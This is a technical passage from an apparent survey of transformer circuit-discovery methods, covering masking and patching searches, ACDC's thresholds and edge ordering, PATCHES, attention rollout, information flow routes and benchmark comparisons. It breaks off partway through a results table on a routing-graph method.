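In the kept-only run, D's digit can read only from its own label, so its stream has no information about N or B and cannot contain $N/B^D$. The circuit still gets most answers right, so the fields must be combined at O[0] and O[1]. This counts against the idea that the question streams carry out the staged calculation.

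### What the links carry

A masking search finds links that the model needs but not what they transmit, and in this case the most obvious way to find that out would have given the wrong answer.

Darade and Thorat trained linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a quantity from the state of a stream. Probes on D's digit recovered $B^D$ at layer 0 with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 1.00, and both $N/B^D$ and its rounded-down value at layer 2 with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The final answer was easiest to read late in O[1], with an $R^2$ of 0.94 at layer 9. These results alone would suggest that D's digit carries out the first stages of the formula and sends the quotient to the output.

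Patching contradicts the idea that the outputs read a quotient at D's digit. In the experiment, the outputs received that digit's keys and values from a donor question. If the outputs read a quotient there, a donor with a different N should change the answer, because the quotient would be different.

| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N, all layers patched | 100% | 0% |
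| B, all layers patched | 100% | 0% |
| D, all layers patched | 0% | 99.84% |
| D, only layer 1 patched | 25.11% | 67.63% |

The route therefore carries information about D, but no information about N or B that affects the answer. The result for layer 1 agrees with the masking results, in which accuracy fell sharply once the mask included that layer. The layer 1 result also varied between networks, with the donor's answer appearing in about 80% of cases in two of them and 43% in the third.

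The null results for N and B are convincing because the same patch, on the same questions, had a nearly complete effect when D changed. Without such a control, a null result could mean that the patch does not work. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) makes such a control a general requirement for interventions on part of a model's internal state.

One reason the probes could read quantities that the outputs did not use is that a stream with access to N, B and D mixes them whether or not the task requires it. Probes recovered much of the same information from untrained networks, in some cases almost as well as from trained ones. Darade and Thorat did check that the quantities were not simply linear functions of the raw inputs. Regressions on N, B and D reached an $R^2$ of only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotients. Merin uses a stricter baseline, which gives the probe a separate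 indicator for every possible value of each input. A probe on a real stream has to beat that baseline before it counts as evidence that the model has combined the inputs at all.

Other models show the same gap. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer, one-head transformers to close nested brackets of different types. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but deleting that information from the residual stream had little effect. Masking the one edge from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random edge. However, further interventions on queries and keys suggested that the decoded directions help steer attention to the right bracket, so a small effect from deletion doesn't prove that the model doesn't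 use the information.

Merin prompted a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, for the capital of the country containing a given city. From layer 12 on, a probe at the last token identified the unstated country with 92% to 100% accuracy. Through layer 20, replacing the entire state at that token with one from a prompt about another country had no effect on the answer. The same replacement at the city's last token, in layers 4 to 12, changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts.

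That last result also shows that models sometimes combine their inputs early. Qwen2.5-7B works out the country at the city's own position and sends it on, an early intermediate result of the kind the base-digit networks lack. The same model behaved more like those networks on two-step arithmetic answered without written working. Merin replaced the states at all five positions between the first step's equation and the token before the answer. The answer changed in the way expected from a relayed intermediate value in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin made the replacement at the operand's own token. The rate was 8% in a second set of pairs, where a relayed final answer would also have shown up, so a weak relay remains possible.

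### What the search leaves whole

The search leaves every MLP active, including those in the two output streams, where the fields come together. Darade and Thorat do not break down the calculation there, so their circuit shows where the output streams get N, B and D from, but not how they turn these into a digit. The model may still compute something like the staged formula inside the output streams.

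The search also masks all 12 heads of a layer together, so if one head needs a link, the circuit keeps it for the other 11. A search that masked each head separately could find that different heads carry different information along the same relation, or that most of them carry nothing useful.

The circuit appears larger than necessary, judging by Darade and Thorat's own figures, and they do not claim that it is minimal. Every kept range starts at layer 0, so the links from D's digit to the outputs include that layer, even though masking it alone lost no points. The order of masking can also make late layers look more useful than they are. With layers 0–3 open, masking layers 4–9 loses only 0.08 points. But once a scan has masked layers 0–2, masking the rest loses 23.79 points, apparently because late reads partly make up for the missing early ones. The scan may therefore keep late layer-edges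 that the finished circuit hardly uses, since it has the early ones. A second pass that removed layers starting with the deepest would probably make the circuit smaller.

Stability across seeds does not show that the circuit is unique either. The three networks share an architecture, a training task and a search procedure, and a procedure biased toward one of two equivalent routes would find the same one every time.

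Some kept links may reflect a quirk of attention more than the task. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention from the last position to the first token does substantial damage, whatever the first token is. When they left the first token unblocked, the largest loss from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. In the base-digit questions, the first token is the label N, and the search keeps links from it to two digits of N. These links may carry information about which field the digits belong to, or they may just give the dig​it positions a harmless place to direct attention. Because the networks can handle all six field orders, running the search on questions that start with B or D could help distinguish these explanations.

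The models are also very small, with at most 13 tokens of context. A 5-layer version, trained with one seed, gave similar masking and patching results, including the nearly perfect selectivity for D. This is some evidence that the results hold in deeper models, but it doesn't show whether they hold for ordinary language.

Averaging the effect of a link over thousands of base-digit questions is meaningful because every question has the same length and the same role at each position. Ordinary sentences lack this regularity, since the fifth token may be a subject in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into spans with fixed roles, so that a one-word subject such as "war" and a two-word subject such as "Black Plague" occupy the same place in the circuit. Language models can write and apply these divisions, with results comparable to those of hand-made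 ones. Haklay and colleagues used gradient scores to find their circuits, but a masking search could use the same spans by blocking all the edges between two of them at once.

### How many evaluations it takes

Let $V$ be the set of streams that become destinations. For each destination $d$, let $c_d$ be the number of earlier streams and $r_d$ the number of times the search scans it. With $L$ layers, each scan tests at most $L$ ranges, so the number of evaluations $E$ satisfies

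$$E \le L \sum_{d \in V} r_d\, c_d.$$

If all $S$ streams enter the circuit and the search scans each of them once, this becomes

$$E \le \frac{L\,S(S-1)}{2}.$$

For 11 streams and 10 layers, that is 550 evaluations. The repeated scans in the table above raise the count to 84 × 10 = 840. The stopping rule and depth limits make the actual number lower.

Each evaluation covers a whole validation set. Each set combines 100 values of N with 5 values of B, and most combinations allow a few digit positions, so it contains roughly 2,000 questions. Each question takes one model run per answer digit. The entire search therefore takes at most about 3.4 million runs per network, which requires little compute for a model of this size.

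The number of evaluations grows roughly with the square of the prompt length. The 15-token "Mary and John" prompt in GPT-2 Small has 105 pairs of different positions, so a full scan of the model's 12 layers takes up to 1,260 evaluations, or 15,120 if it treats the 12 heads in each layer separately. A 1,000-token prompt would take about 6 million evaluations even without separating heads.

Working backwards lowers this limit only if most streams stay out of the circuit. If 20 of the 1,000 streams became destinations and the search scanned each once, the limit would fall to about 240,000 evaluations. In the base-digit networks, all 11 streams entered the circuit, so the backward order ruled out no pairs. Backward searches that rank sources by a score instead of masking each one avoid most of these evaluations.

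Grouping tokens into spans reduces the number of evaluations much further. Dividing the 1,000 tokens into ten spans leaves 45 pairs and at most 540 evaluations in GPT-2 Small. But the search is coarser, because it must keep or remove all the edges between two spans together, even if only one of them is necessary.

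## How does ACDC search backward through a model's components?

ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, works backward from the model's output, testing component edges rather than token edges. Once it removes an edge, it runs every later test without that edge. Darade and Thorat's search also works backward, but it tests each link in an otherwise intact model and removes all the rejected links together at the end.

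### The algorithm

ACDC takes as input a graph $G$ of the model, a set of prompts each paired with a corrupted version, and a threshold $\tau > 0$. It first runs the model on the corrupted prompts and stores the value that each edge carries.

1. Let the current circuit $H$ be the whole graph $G$.
2. Sort the components so that the output comes first and each component comes before the ones it reads from.
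3. Take the next component $v$ and go through the components $w$ that feed it, one at a time.
4. Temporarily remove the edge from $w$ to $v$. It now carries its corrupted value, as does every edge removed earlier.
5. Run the prompts and measure the average KL divergence from the full model. Make the removal permanent if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H\big) < \tau.$$

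Otherwise, put the edge back.

6. After testing all of $v$'s incoming edges, move on to the next component. After the last one, return $H$.

Starting at the output lets ACDC remove whole branches. Once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, nothing it computes can reach the output, so removing its incoming edges doesn't change the divergence, and ACDC removes them too. A search that started at the embedding would have to decide whether to keep early edges before determining whether any later component used them.

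A component can also keep its link to the output but lose all its inputs, if removing each one has little effect on the output. Conmy and colleagues later removed such components from their IOI circuit by dropping every edge that was not on a path from the input. The output stayed the same because those edges carried only corrupted values.

### What the threshold controls

The threshold limits the damage from each removal, not the total. If ten edges each raise the divergence by 0.04, a threshold of 0.05 removes all ten, and the circuit ends up 0.4 away from the full model. Conmy and colleagues' results on the docstring task show how far the total can exceed $\tau$:

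| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Hand-found circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

At the higher threshold, the final divergence is more than twelve times $\tau$. The 34-edge circuit closely resembles the one found by hand, but both have a negative logit difference, meaning that on average they score a wrong parameter name above the right one. ACDC can therefore reproduce a human's circuit well without producing one that is sufficient by this measure, so its result still needs a separate kept-only test.

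The threshold also determines which parts of the mechanism appear. On IOI, a run with $\tau = 0.0575$ returned nine heads, all of them in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. That run used a simpler graph that did not split heads into query, key and value. With $\tau = 0.00398$ on the full graph, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges and found more of the documented heads, but also several that the earlier work had not identified. Conmy and colleagues give no rule for choosing $\tau$ in advance. They ran the search at many thresholds, and each run tests every edge on all the prompts.

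### Two edges, either of which is enough

Suppose that heads A and B each send the value 1 to an MLP, which computes

$$m(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $x$ is the sum of its inputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLP outputs 1 if it receives either value or both, and 0 if it receives neither. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer toy transformer of this kind, which works as an OR gate.

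To add invented probabilities, suppose the model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1 when the MLP outputs 1, and 0.5 each when it outputs 0. The KL divergence between these two predictions is 0.37. With $\tau = 0.05$, the results are:

| Procedure | First test | Second test | Edges kept | Final divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each edge alone, against the full model | Remove A: rise of 0 | Remove B: rise of 0 | Neither | 0.37 |
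| ACDC, A first | Remove A: rise of 0 | Remove B: rise of 0.37 | B | 0 |
| ACDC, B first | Remove B: rise of 0 | Remove A: rise of 0.37 | A | 0 |

When either of two edges can compensate for the loss of the other, testing each one alone discards both, and the remaining circuit is not sufficient. ACDC keeps one because it tests the second edge after removing the first. Which edge it keeps depends only on the order in which it tests them. In the toy transformer, ACDC kept exactly one of the two inputs.

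The order can also affect the circuit's size. In the earlier example with a direct edge *a* and a relay made of edges *b* and *c*, a sequential search that tests *a* first removes it and keeps both relay edges. If the search tests *c* first, it removes *c*, keeps *a* and later removes *b*, which no longer leads anywhere.

A restoration test finds both inputs to an OR gate, because restoring either A or B in the corrupted run changes the MLP's output from 0 to 1. It misses both inputs to an AND gate, because restoring only one leaves the output at 0. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore combine restoration with removal. Their version of ACDC removes an edge only if the change from removing it in the clean run and the change from restoring it in the corrupted run add up to less than $\tau$.

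They tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 Small. The combined circuits matched the full model about as well as ordinary ACDC circuits of the same size, but knocking out the combined circuits did more damage, as expected of circuits that include both edges of a redundant pair.

### How much the order changes real circuits

Sorting from output to input does not fully determine the order, because each component has many possible sources. Conmy and colleagues normally went from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. In the induction task, they got better results by going through each layer's heads in increasing order. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so there is no principled reason to prefer either direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the order of the sources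 significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits.

The size of the effect is known for IOI in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, kept the threshold at 0.00398 and changed only the order of the heads within each layer:

| | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
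| Zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

The edges common to all runs make up only about half of an average circuit with interchange ablation, and about a seventh with zero ablation. A researcher who runs ACDC once cannot tell which edges depend on how the heads are numbered. Repeating the search with shuffled orders would identify them, but each repeat requires a full search.

Redundant edges explain at least some of this variation. When Chen, Yang and colleagues compared 30 circuits of 500 edges for IOI, pairs of ordinary ACDC circuits differed by about 15 more edges than pairs from the combined search. The gap grew to 127 edges for circuits of 5,000. They also found that edges in the same OR gate almost always come from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which detect repeated text, can supply the same signal to a head that steers attention away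 from the repeated name.

Testing edges one at a time can also fail when the edges are not simple alternatives like A and B. Chen, Jin and colleagues identified three edges in GPT-2 that form a chain from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left IOI accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A search that tested each edge alone would discard all three and miss the damage from losing them together.

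### The 2023 evaluation

Conmy and colleagues' best-known result is on the Greater-Than task. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, all of which belonged to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. The selected edges covered all five component types in that circuit.

This shows that ACDC can avoid false positives, but not that it recovers the whole circuit. ACDC found 26% of the 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-found circuit. That version is approximate, since they linked every member of one group of components to every member of another wherever the original diagram had an arrow between the groups. The run used $\tau = 0.01585$, with the difference in probability between valid and invalid years as the metric instead of KL divergence.

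A broader test treated circuit discovery as a classification problem, in which the search must decide whether each edge belongs to the hand-found circuit. Varying the threshold changes both the share of that circuit's edges that the search recovers and the share of other edges that it wrongly includes. Plotting the first share against the second gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing.

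They compared ACDC with two older techniques that they adapted to the problem. Subnetwork Probing learns an on-off mask over components by gradient descent, with a penalty for each component it keeps. Head importance scoring estimates the effect of corrupting a component $C$ from a gradient,

$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i) - C(x_i')\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|,$$

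where $C(x_i)$ and $C(x_i')$ are the component's outputs on a clean prompt and its corrupted partner, and $F$ is the score of interest. It then keeps the $k$ highest-scoring components. On the OR gate, it kept neither head, because a small change to one has no effect while the other is active.

The five tasks were Docstring, Greater-Than, IOI and two algorithms that a tool called Tracr had compiled into tiny transformers. One computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list. For each method, the areas under the curve were:

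| Task and replacement values | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring, corrupted | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than, corrupted | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI, corrupted | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Proportion of "x", corrupted | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| List reversal, corrupted | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Proportion of "x", zeros | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
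| List reversal, zeros | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

ACDC does better in the first three rows, but the comparison is not quite fair because the two older methods choose whole components, and Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between the chosen components as selected. When they scored components instead of edges, ACDC still did better on all three tasks.

However, ACDC's lead depends on using KL divergence. When the search optimised each task's own score instead, ACDC's area fell to 0.589 on IOI and to 0.461 on Greater-Than, the latter worse than random guessing. The 68-edge result used the same Greater-Than score, so one well-chosen threshold can give a clean circuit even when the method does badly across the full range of thresholds.

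On the compiled models, ACDC did poorly with corrupted values but recovered both circuits exactly with zeros, at any positive threshold. This means that removing an unused edge had essentially no effect, which is rarely true in trained language models. Zeros were not better in general. With KL divergence, they reduced ACDC's area under the curve on IOI from 0.869 to 0.539. Miller and colleagues' analysis suggests that ACDC failed on the compiled models because the ablation did not match the reference circuit, not because of the search itself.

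Conmy and colleagues also ran the three methods on networks whose weights they had scrambled to remove the behaviour, so any circuit found there would be spurious. When activations were replaced with zeros, the two older methods could still bring the scrambled networks' predictions closer to the original model's. Subnetwork Probing could also do this to some extent with corrupted values. This was some evidence that ACDC is less likely than the other two methods to find circuits that don't exist.

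Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits, which people traced by hand, probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones, so an automated search can score lower for correctly including or omitting an edge. Methods with similar areas under the curve can also perform differently at the circuit sizes researchers care about. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) compares ACDC with two gradient-based methods and with GCL, a graph-learning method. The areas were similar, but GCL recovered fewer of the reference edges when circuits could be no larger than the reference.

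In their seminar notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2024), Atkinson and Prakash call ACDC's results relatively poor and attribute its influence mainly to the idea that researchers could automate circuit discovery and score it against known circuits. That seems fair to the 2023 results, but researchers still use the algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose it for their 2026 experiments partly because methods that rank edges independently can return disconnected sets that do not work as circuits.

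### Edges that work against the right answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are among the heads in GPT-2 Small that push the output away from the correct name on IOI. A circuit needs their effect to reproduce the full model's prediction, but does better without them if it only has to give the right answer.

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.80 and "John" 0.20, and removing one harmful edge raises "Mary" to 0.90. The logit difference rises from 1.39 to 2.20, so a search that maximises this difference will drop the edge at any threshold. Conmy and colleagues saw this in practice. Their searches for a high logit difference never recovered the negative heads, and some of the resulting IOI circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

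KL divergence penalises the change because the prediction has moved away from the full model's, but the penalty may be small. In the example it is 0.044, so ACDC would drop the edge at $\tau = 0.0575$ and keep it at $\tau = 0.00398$, the two thresholds from the IOI runs above. In those runs, the negative heads appeared only at the lower threshold.

Earlier removals can lead ACDC to discard a harmful edge even at a low threshold. Suppose ACDC has already removed some helpful edges, and the current circuit gives "Mary" a probability of only 0.70. Removing the harmful edge, with the same effect on the logits as before, raises this to 0.84. The divergence from the full model falls from 0.026 to 0.006, so ACDC removes the edge whatever the value of $\tau$. This removal partly cancels the error from removing the helpful edges, so the smaller circuit looks more faithful.

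Conmy and colleagues tried a rule that removes an edge only if doing so changes the score little in either direction. This should keep harmful edges, but on IOI it recovered the reference circuit less well than either KL divergence or logit difference. Searches that build a circuit by adding components can also miss harmful ones. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) started with the most influential heads and added those that improved accuracy. He notes that such a search may omit negative heads, which reduce the model's confidence as a hedge against uncertainty.

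Whether an edge is harmful can also depend on which other edges are active. The three-edge chain that Chen, Jin and colleagues found runs through head 10.7, one of the negative heads. With every other edge set to zero, this chain still favours the correct name on 86.7% of IOI prompts.

### Searching over whole circuits with PATCHES

A search that never reconsiders a removal can end with a larger circuit than necessary. To avoid this, *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) introduces PATCHES, which tests complete candidate circuits instead of single removals. The paper applies it to a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points, and looks for circuits that write a particular operator, such as "sin" or "log", as the next symbol.

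PATCHES chooses heads and MLPs in the model's encoder, the part that reads the data points, and does not separate the edges between them. It represents each candidate as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per component, and removes every component whose number exceeds 0.5. It then looks for the candidate $C$ with the lowest value of

$$F(C) = |C| + 100 \sum_{i} \max\big(0,\, T_i - S_i(C)\big),$$

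where $|C|$ is the number of components kept, $S_i(C)$ is the circuit's score on measure $i$, and $T_i$ is the required score. Falling short by 0.01 on one measure costs as much as keeping one extra component. A circuit gains nothing by exceeding the required scores, so beyond that point only its size matters.

PATCHES searches for good candidates with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. In each round, it draws 40 candidates from a multivariate normal distribution, scores them and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also updates the distribution's covariances, which record which components tend to enter or leave good circuits together. After 250 rounds, or 10,000 candidates, it tries removing components one at a time to check for unnecessary ones, and rarely finds any. Because each new candidate can change many components at once, the search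 can replace one group with another even if every intermediate step would make the circuit worse.

The comparison method, iterative patching, removes components one at a time in alternating backward and forward sweeps until it can remove no more. Van Breda and Acar ran it and PATCHES in 24 settings, which differed in the operator, the replacement values and the score. PATCHES found the smaller circuit in 22 settings, tied in one, and found a circuit one component larger in the other. Its circuits averaged 66 components, compared with 83 for iterative patching.

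The larger circuits did not generalise better. Each search used 100 formulas, with 400 others held back for testing. Van Breda and Acar single out two iterative-patching circuits, one for "log" and one for "sin", that failed on the held-out formulas although the PATCHES circuits for the same settings passed. The difference in size is consistent, but two cases are weak evidence about generalisation. However, only 13 of the 28 PATCHES circuits met all the criteria for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

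These results are stronger evidence against irreversible one-at-a-time removal in general than against ACDC in particular, because iterative patching removed whole components and did not use ACDC's KL rule. PATCHES would also be hard to apply to ACDC's graph, because the standard form of CMA-ES would have to maintain about 542 million distinct variances and covariances for the 32,923 component edges of GPT-2 Small.

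## Can a circuit be read from a single forward pass?

ACDC tests tens of thousands of edges in GPT-2 Small one at a time, rerunning the model for each one. A single forward pass, meaning one ordinary run of the model, produces every attention weight, value vector and internal state, and several methods select a circuit largely from these numbers. Most of them don't need a corrupted version of each prompt, so researchers can apply them to almost any text, and measuring the edges does not put the model into an unnatural state.

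However, an ordinary run shows only what each link carried while all the others were working, not whether the model would still give the answer with only the selected links. Checking that requires a kept-only test, in which the model is run again with only those links, and few of the papers that introduced these methods include a thorough one.

### Why a large attention weight can mean little

The simplest approach, keeping the token edges with the largest attention weights, can discard edges that contribute more to a head's output, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector and these vectors vary in length. Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. The first position contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second a vector of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

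Language models regularly produce large attention weights that have little effect. Franco and Crovella (2024) note in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that heads normally put their weight on the first token when their output would contribute nothing meaningful. A search by attention weight alone would fill the circuit with links to the first token.

A position can also have a large effect while receiving little attention. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer trained on a number-theory problem, whose input positions correspond to whole numbers. The positions for 11 and 13 received the most attention across the layers. When the researchers patched each position in turn, the position for 31 had the largest effect, although its attention weight was below 0.01 in the head listed in the paper. The position for 13 came second, and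 11 was not in the top ten.

Depth causes a further problem. By the upper layers, the state at "drink" may contain information from "Mary", so a head that attends to "drink" may be collecting the name. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two early remedies, which both follow attention back through all the layers to the input tokens. They average the heads in each layer and give the residual connection, which carries a state forward unchanged, half the total weight:

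$$A = 0.5\,W_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,I.$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from layer to layer, so the weight of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a token's total is the sum over all its paths. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow from a state back to a token, so the smallest weight on a path limits its flow. For example, if "drink" puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary" in one layer and "to" puts 0.4 on "drink" in the next, the adjusted weights are 0.3 and 0.2. This path contributes 0.06 to the rollout and can carry a flow of up to 0.2.

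Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow in a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with an unknown-word marker and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. At the top layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage was much smaller in a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, where the top-layer correlations with a gradient-based measure of importance were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

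Neither remedy accounts for value vectors, and both produce a score for each input word rather than a set of links. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both are biased towards early tokens in models like GPT-2, where early tokens have more routes to the output.

### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) measures what each link adds to a state instead of how much attention the link receives. The graph contains every head's links between token positions, plus the residual and MLP links inside each stream. The search works backward from the final state at the position that predicts the next token.

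1. Write the current state as the sum of the vectors that form it. After an attention block, these are the state before the block and one vector for each position that each head reads from. After an MLP, they are the state before it and the MLP's output.
2. Score each vector by how close it is to the sum.
3. Keep the links whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
4. Repeat from the states at the other end of those links until the search reaches the input.

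For a state $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the score of the vector $z_j$ is

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The scores of all the vectors that enter a state add up to 1. For attention, Ferrando and Voita add the scores of all the heads that link the same two positions.

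An invented example with two coordinates shows how the formula works and where it can fail. Let the first coordinate measure support for "Mary" over "John", and let the second measure something that has no bearing on the choice. Four vectors form the state at the final "to":

| Incoming vector | Coordinates | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before the attention block | (1, 5) | 4 | 6 | 0.55 |
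| Head reading from "Mary" | (3, 0) | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Head reading from "store" | (0, 2) | 8 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Second head reading from "Mary" | (−1, 0) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **(3, 7)** | | **11** | **1** |

With $\tau = 0.04$, the value that Ferrando and Voita use in their "Mary" example, the search keeps the first three links. It keeps the link from "store", which does nothing to separate the two names, but drops the second head that reads from "Mary", although that head reduces the support for "Mary" from 4 to 3. The score measures how much a vector resembles the state it joins, not how much it affects the answer, and a vector that mostly opposes the sum gets zero. The search may therefore miss heads that push against the correct name, like those in GPT-2 Small.

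The method also treats attention weights as constants, so it does not trace why a head attends where it does. The search can still find the heads that shift the attention of GPT-2 Small's copying heads away from "John", because their output enters the "to" stream. But it scores them by how much they change that stream rather than how much they redirect attention.

### Overlap with known heads, and the choice of contrast

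Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with the hand-found circuits for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small by counting how often each head had at least one link in the routes. On IOI, the routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, plus several heads outside the hand-found circuit that appeared on nearly every prompt. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the frequencies for prompts with three different names, these general-purpose heads disappeared. Heads that read from the previous token were also important for both kinds of prompt, so they help the model handle the sentence but are not specific to IOI.

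This comparison supports the method only as a way of finding relevant heads. It does not test individual edges, and the routes contain many heads outside the known circuits. Speed is a clearer advantage. Ferrando and Voita report that the method took 5 seconds on a task that took ACDC 8 minutes.

Ferrando and Voita also tested the contrast that Hanna and colleagues had used for Greater-Than, in which the first year ends in 01. The heads important for the original prompts remained important for these. When the first year ended in 00, the known greater-than heads became less important. Ferrando and Voita point out that 01 still requires some comparison, because 00 would be a wrong continuation. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the chosen contrast.

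The result shows that 01 and 00 isolate different behaviours, but it doesn't refute the original circuit. Ferrando and Voita measured how often a head was active, not what it wrote. A head can be equally active after "1732" and after "1701" while passing on different information about the year, and interchange ablation would detect that difference.

The main benefit of doing without contrasts is that the method works on ordinary text. In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita found that previous-token heads and heads that join the pieces of a split word were among the most important in their layers. Some heads mattered for code or non-English text but little elsewhere. They also found that the first full stop in a text often passes through most layers almost unchanged and functions much like a start-of-text marker for later tokens. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation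 such as "St." A search restricted to fixed templates could easily miss such a pattern.

### A kept-only test of the routes

The benchmark of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, supplied the kept-only test that the original work lacked. They adapted the closeness score to component edges, built circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, and replaced everything else with values from corrupted prompts. At each size, they measured faithfulness as the share of the logit difference recovered, with the fully ablated model as the zero point. Their summary score is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better. The scores on IOI were:

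| Selection method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| A gradient method (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Half of this area comes from circuits with between 50% and 100% of the edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any tested size below 100% would score 0.75. The score of 0.83 for Llama is worse, so at some sizes the circuit must have been further from the full model than the fully ablated model was.

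The routes did better on arithmetic in Llama, scoring 0.22 compared with 0.75 for random edges. They beat random edges in eight of the 11 combinations of task and model, though sometimes only slightly. They also did reasonably well on a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Their area under the ROC curve for identifying the right edges was 0.71, the same as for EAP-IG-inputs.

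The test favours methods that choose their edges using the same corrupted prompts, because interchange ablation lets a circuit leave out general-purpose parts with little effect on its score. The routes include many such parts. This bias could explain poor results for small circuits, but it is a less convincing explanation for scores near 0.75, which suggest that even circuits with half the edges recovered little. The adaptation may also have contributed, because it pools links across positions, losing the token edges that the original method traces. These results are therefore strong evidence against using the closeness score to select component edges for IOI, but only indirect evidence about the original routes.

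### A routing graph and a knockout test

In September 2026, Manvi and Tajreen, in *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026), proposed an even simpler method. They score the token edge from position $j$ to position $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$ by its attention weight times the length of the value vector:

$$s = A[\ell, h, i, j] \cdot \|V[\ell, h, j]\|_2.$$

The score builds on Kobayashi et al. (2020), who showed that a head's output depends on both the attention weight and the transformed value. Manvi and Tajreen use the value before the output matrix, which takes less compute but does not measure how much of that value the head writes to the residual stream.

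The search starts at the position that gives the answer and takes the 15 incoming edges with the highest scores. It repeats this from the positions those edges came from, for four hops in total. It ignores the first token and every position's link to itself. The published description does not require each hop to use an earlier layer than the one before, so information may be unable to flow along some chains.

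To check the result, Manvi and Tajreen masked the selected edges in the full model and compared the damage with that from masking ten random sets of the same size. They used 100 prompts for each combination of task and model. The table gives the drop in the correct token's logit for induction and in the logit difference for IOI. The last column gives the number of prompts on which masking the selected edges did no more damage than masking random ones.

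| Task and model | Average edges selected | Fall, selected edges | Fall, random edges | Prompts with no extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, GPT-2 Small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction, GPT-2 Medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction, Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
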